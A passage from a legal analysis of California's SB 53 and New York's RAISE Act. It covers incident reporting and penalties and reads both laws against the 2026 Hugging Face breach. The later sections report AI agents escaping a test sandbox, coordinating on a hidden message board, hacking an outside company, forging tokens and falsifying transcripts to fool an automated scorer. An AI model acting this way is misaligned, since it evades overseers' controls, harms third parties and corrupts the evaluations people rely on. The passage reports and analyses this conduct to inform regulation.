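**A prong has no threshold.** This is the easiest failure to find. A framework can also omit part of a prong. For example, OpenAI's weapons tiers cover biology and chemistry but not radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer might reasonably believe that its models pose no material risk in the missing area. If so, it should explain that in the framework, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

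**A threshold has no test.** The framework may describe a worrying ability vividly without naming a result that would show a model has it. Wording such as "could meaningfully increase the risk" raises the question of who decides, and from what evidence. Expert judgement can be a legitimate test, especially for weapons, but the framework should explain how the experts reach it.

**An assessment is missing from the transparency report.** Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for cyberattacks, pathogens and evading control, but summarises only the first two tests in its report for a new model. Either the developer never ran the third test, which probably breaches its framework, or it ran the test and left out the result, which breaches the reporting duty. An outsider can spot the omission without knowing which happened.

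The reporting duty covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its framework. If the framework doesn't include a test for evading control, the report can leave the subject out and still be complete. A checker therefore has to read the two documents together, starting with the framework.

**The developer departs from its own framework.** The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of failure, although it concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a High cyber rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards, and a clearer sentence in the framework would have prevented the argument.

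A developer can avoid breaching its framework by changing it first. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but neither law requires anyone to approve the change. On a literal reading, a company could weaken a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new wording on 31 March. The company would still have to publish its transparency report by 5 March, and a misleading description of the threshold in that report would be a separate violation.

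### Penalties and who enforces them

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General only | Attorney General |
| Violations it covers | Missing or non-compliant documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking the framework | The same |
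| Penalty for failing to register | No registration duty | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs |

In both states, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Neither act specifies how to count violations. If a developer promised weekly tests and missed ten, that might be one violation or ten. The maximum penalty would be $1 million or $10 million in California, and $1 million or $28 million in New York.

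These fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and at that level $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

ARI complains that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to build up his own expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

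New York launched a registration portal and an enforcement unit in November 2026. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

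None of that information concerns thresholds or safeguards, so a company's name on the list doesn't mean anyone has approved its framework. DIGIT can impose the daily penalty itself after notice and a hearing, but only the Attorney General can bring the civil action for a defective framework. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

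California's first major case over a rogue model, filed on 16 November 2026, relies at least formally on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The case followed a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

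The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

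OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents acting against its instructions or goals. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The same facts could support a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company didn't carry out, the state could seek a penalty without proving that the attack came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. A claim about misleading statements would be harder, because the state would have to show that OpenAI's assurances were about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework. OpenAI could also respond that they were reasonable and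 made in good faith.

California's unfair competition law covers illegal business practices as well as fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 might also enter the case that way. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The state is also using the older laws to seek a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

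## Deciding whether an event must be reported

California officials say that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to the state. Whether they are right depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is only partly based on the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same way.

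### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | Harm needed | Link to the three prongs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, probably above the size threshold | The harm must come through one of them |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None, though the facts may resemble evading control |
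| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

None of the four requires the developer to have released the model. The reporting system in each state must record whether an incident involved internal use, so the drafters must have expected reports about models that no customer had used.

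Two kinds of reportable event require an injury, but any injury counts, even one broken finger. If thieves copy the weights of a very dangerous model but haven't yet hurt anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft.

The second kind is harder to interpret. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" most naturally means that a disaster above the size threshold has happened. On that reading, a nerve gas attack that kills 12 people isn't reportable, even if a model gave the attackers expert-level help throughout. The other kinds don't cover the attack either, because nobody stole any weights or lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer.

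The phrase can also be read more widely. It treats harm as a result of the risk materialising, so arguably the risk materialises when the attack takes place, and any harm from the attack counts. The narrower reading is probably right, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it after a chemical attack.

Legislators narrowed the list of reportable incidents. A mid-2025 press release from Wiener on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples and did not mention injury. A later committee analysis on the California State Assembly website lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

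### What the agents did at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they could get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

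From 8 July 2026, agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, found users' credentials that were already publicly exposed, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that serve its datasets), took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

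Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

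### Three categories that depend on harm

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control.

The breach comes closer to a materialised catastrophic risk, at least in the agents' conduct. It was a cyberattack, and no human chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the break-in, so the autonomous conduct prong fits well. OpenAI's responders had looked into earlier activity by agents on 27 June and advised that the evaluation could continue, but that was hardly meaningful supervision of a later attack they didn't know about.

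The evading control prong fits less well. The agents got around the controls that isolated them, but OpenAI could still stop them. It began doing so after investigating an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The event doesn't have to fit this prong, because one prong is enough.

The breach was too small to qualify. The agents took credentials, code and a limited amount of data, and nothing published so far suggests losses near $1 billion, even if Hugging Face's clean-up costs count as property damage. Under the wider reading of this category, harm on that scale would not need to have occurred, but the state would still have to show that the attack carried a foreseeable and material risk of it. That would be difficult because the attack's main purpose was to cheat on a test.

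### Could the deception category apply?

Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report.

The agents certainly used deception. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, by making a transcript show one command when the agent had run another. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they believed would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up that check.

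OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test and not deception "against the frontier developer". But OpenAI was running the test, and its staff would need accurate transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

The forged credentials are probably better evidence. On 26 June, agents sent Artifactory a forged access token, and the service mistakenly returned a valid one with administrator privileges. Using a forged token on a machine still deceives the company, just as using a fake pass to get through an office gate does. The forgery also fits the words "subvert the controls" more closely than a doctored transcript does.

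**The evaluation exclusion.** SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that injured someone during a test. The evaluation must also be "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* claims that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which goes further than the statute.

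ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but only of assigned targets, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI might reply that it had asked for hacking with the safeguards off, and that attacking the test environment was an extreme form of this. That is hard to argue when its technical report calls the models' actions unintended and its separate post about the incident describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The exclusion certainly can't cover some agents' use of Artifactory in May to get around internet restrictions during ordinary training runs.

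The hardest condition to meet is that the event **materially increased catastrophic risk**. The acts don't specify a baseline for the increase, but a sensible one would be the risk as the developer understood it before the event. Against that baseline, the breach was alarming because hundreds of agents had coordinated a long attack on a real company, using previously unknown flaws, with no human directing them.

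The condition concerns the "manner" of the deception, and an impressive attack doesn't prove that the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Small edits to transcripts are weak evidence of that, while a forged token that gives agents administrative control of the service meant to contain them is stronger evidence. OpenAI could answer that its released products have safeguards these agents lacked, and that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release.

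The deception category therefore arguably applied, and a cautious developer would have filed a report. A court could reasonably disagree, mainly because of the last condition.

### What California officials, Wiener and OpenAI said

Pho (2026) reports the state's position in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...".

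Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the detailed findings on falsified transcripts and forged tokens weren't yet public. Neither quoted statement addresses the deception category. The office receives the incident reports, so its view matters in practice but doesn't bind a court.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the vetoed bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting without a user's request. He had earlier told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but thought the work was unfinished. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

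Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The developer decides whether an event qualifies, and the state may never hear about events the developer decides don't. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

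OpenAI didn't respond to Mission Local's request for comment. It disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

### An unreportable event can still be evidence of catastrophic risk

Three of the four reporting categories depend on harm that has already occurred, but a developer's framework has to address harm that could occur. A developer that stops investigating an event once it decides the event isn't reportable may therefore miss some of the best evidence about its own models.

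Asking what kept the harm small helps in deciding whether an event must be reported. In the Hugging Face case, the agents happened to be looking for information about a test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Many of the agents also stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. None of this shows that OpenAI's safeguards worked. If the agents had been looking for something held by a company that supplies software to hospitals, a similar attack might have injured more than 50 people.

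That doesn't prove the risk was material. But both acts require the framework to cover internal use, so it isn't enough for OpenAI to point out that the main model was never meant for release.

The state may still receive some of this evidence without an incident report. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that developers must already assess the risk of models evading oversight during internal use. If OpenAI reassessed that risk after the breach, it would have to include the result in its regular confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. However, a summary may contain much less detail than an incident report and could arrive up to three months later.

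### The Anthropic breaches and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents. If nobody was hurt and the losses were small, only the deception category could apply.

For that category, it matters how the models got out. Engadget says they broke out of their test environments, while Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. If a model reached a real network because its developer left a connection open, it may not have deceived anyone, and the case that it evaded control is weaker. It may still have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, so the developer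 should examine the breaches under the autonomous conduct prong.

An OpenAI agent also opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The location doesn't affect whether the event must be reported, but opening a medical file doesn't physically injure anyone, even if it seriously breaches privacy. The event is therefore reportable only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category requires.

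The opposite result could follow if the agent had also altered a patient's allergy record and a doctor relying on that record had prescribed a drug that killed the patient. A single death would be enough to require a report if OpenAI had lost control of the agent. A developer that finds an agent in a health system should therefore check what the agent changed as well as what it read.

### When the deadline starts

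| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Goes to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |

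New York's second trigger stops a developer from delaying its report by putting off a formal decision. California's "discovering" is less clear, since it could mean either learning that the event happened or realising that it meets the legal definition. The first reading is safer, because the second would give a company more time to report if it was slow to consult its lawyers.

OpenAI's timeline shows how much this could matter. The table below assumes, for illustration, that what the company knew on each date amounted to a critical safety incident and that both acts were in force.

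| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff had found | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June | Agents using Artifactory to communicate and to move around the network | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | An administrator-level takeover of Artifactory | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

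If the 5 July discovery had been reportable, New York would have received a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. California might not have received one until a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. A company shouldn't assume that its deadline starts only when news reaches senior staff. No outsider appears to have established what OpenAI knew and when, because the terms of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded the company's own investigation process.

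The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. Suppose a model escapes and starts interfering with an ambulance service, but nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the model has deceived its developer in the required way, neither act expressly requires a warning within 24 hours. The developer should still call the police, and other laws may require it to.

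A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Developers can amend it later, so they have little reason to wait for an investigation to finish before filing. Reports are exempt from both states' public records laws. The public will get only anonymised and aggregated information, published each year from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

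### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from circumventing internal controls.

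The wording Engadget quotes calls for monitoring and security, but not for changing the four categories or requiring a report when monitoring finds something. If legislators adopted only that wording, a developer might have to detect a breach like the one at Hugging Face without having to report it to California. The proposal also wouldn't clearly cover a model that shut down another company's systems without reading anything confidential.

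*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request could protect OpenAI's lead, because competitors may not be able to absorb the costs as easily. The expert is Darren Kimura, a chief executive. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Legislators could address much of this objection by applying the duty only to large frontier developers, although some of those are much smaller than OpenAI.

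OpenAI has changed its position on SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed the company among the bill's opponents in 2025. Diario TI considers the change more of a shift in emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom that August argued for harmonised rules without naming the bill.

Other critics want different remedies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to take further measures against loss of control. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, still prefers federal regulation. In early September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree on a common pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying they don't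 see this as a replacement for government action.

California doesn't appear to have amended the incident rules by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills. On 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to get enough information about serious incidents to the government. Legislators couldn't introduce bills for the new session until 7 December, so a change to the four categories is unlikely before 2027. New York may be able to move sooner, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule.
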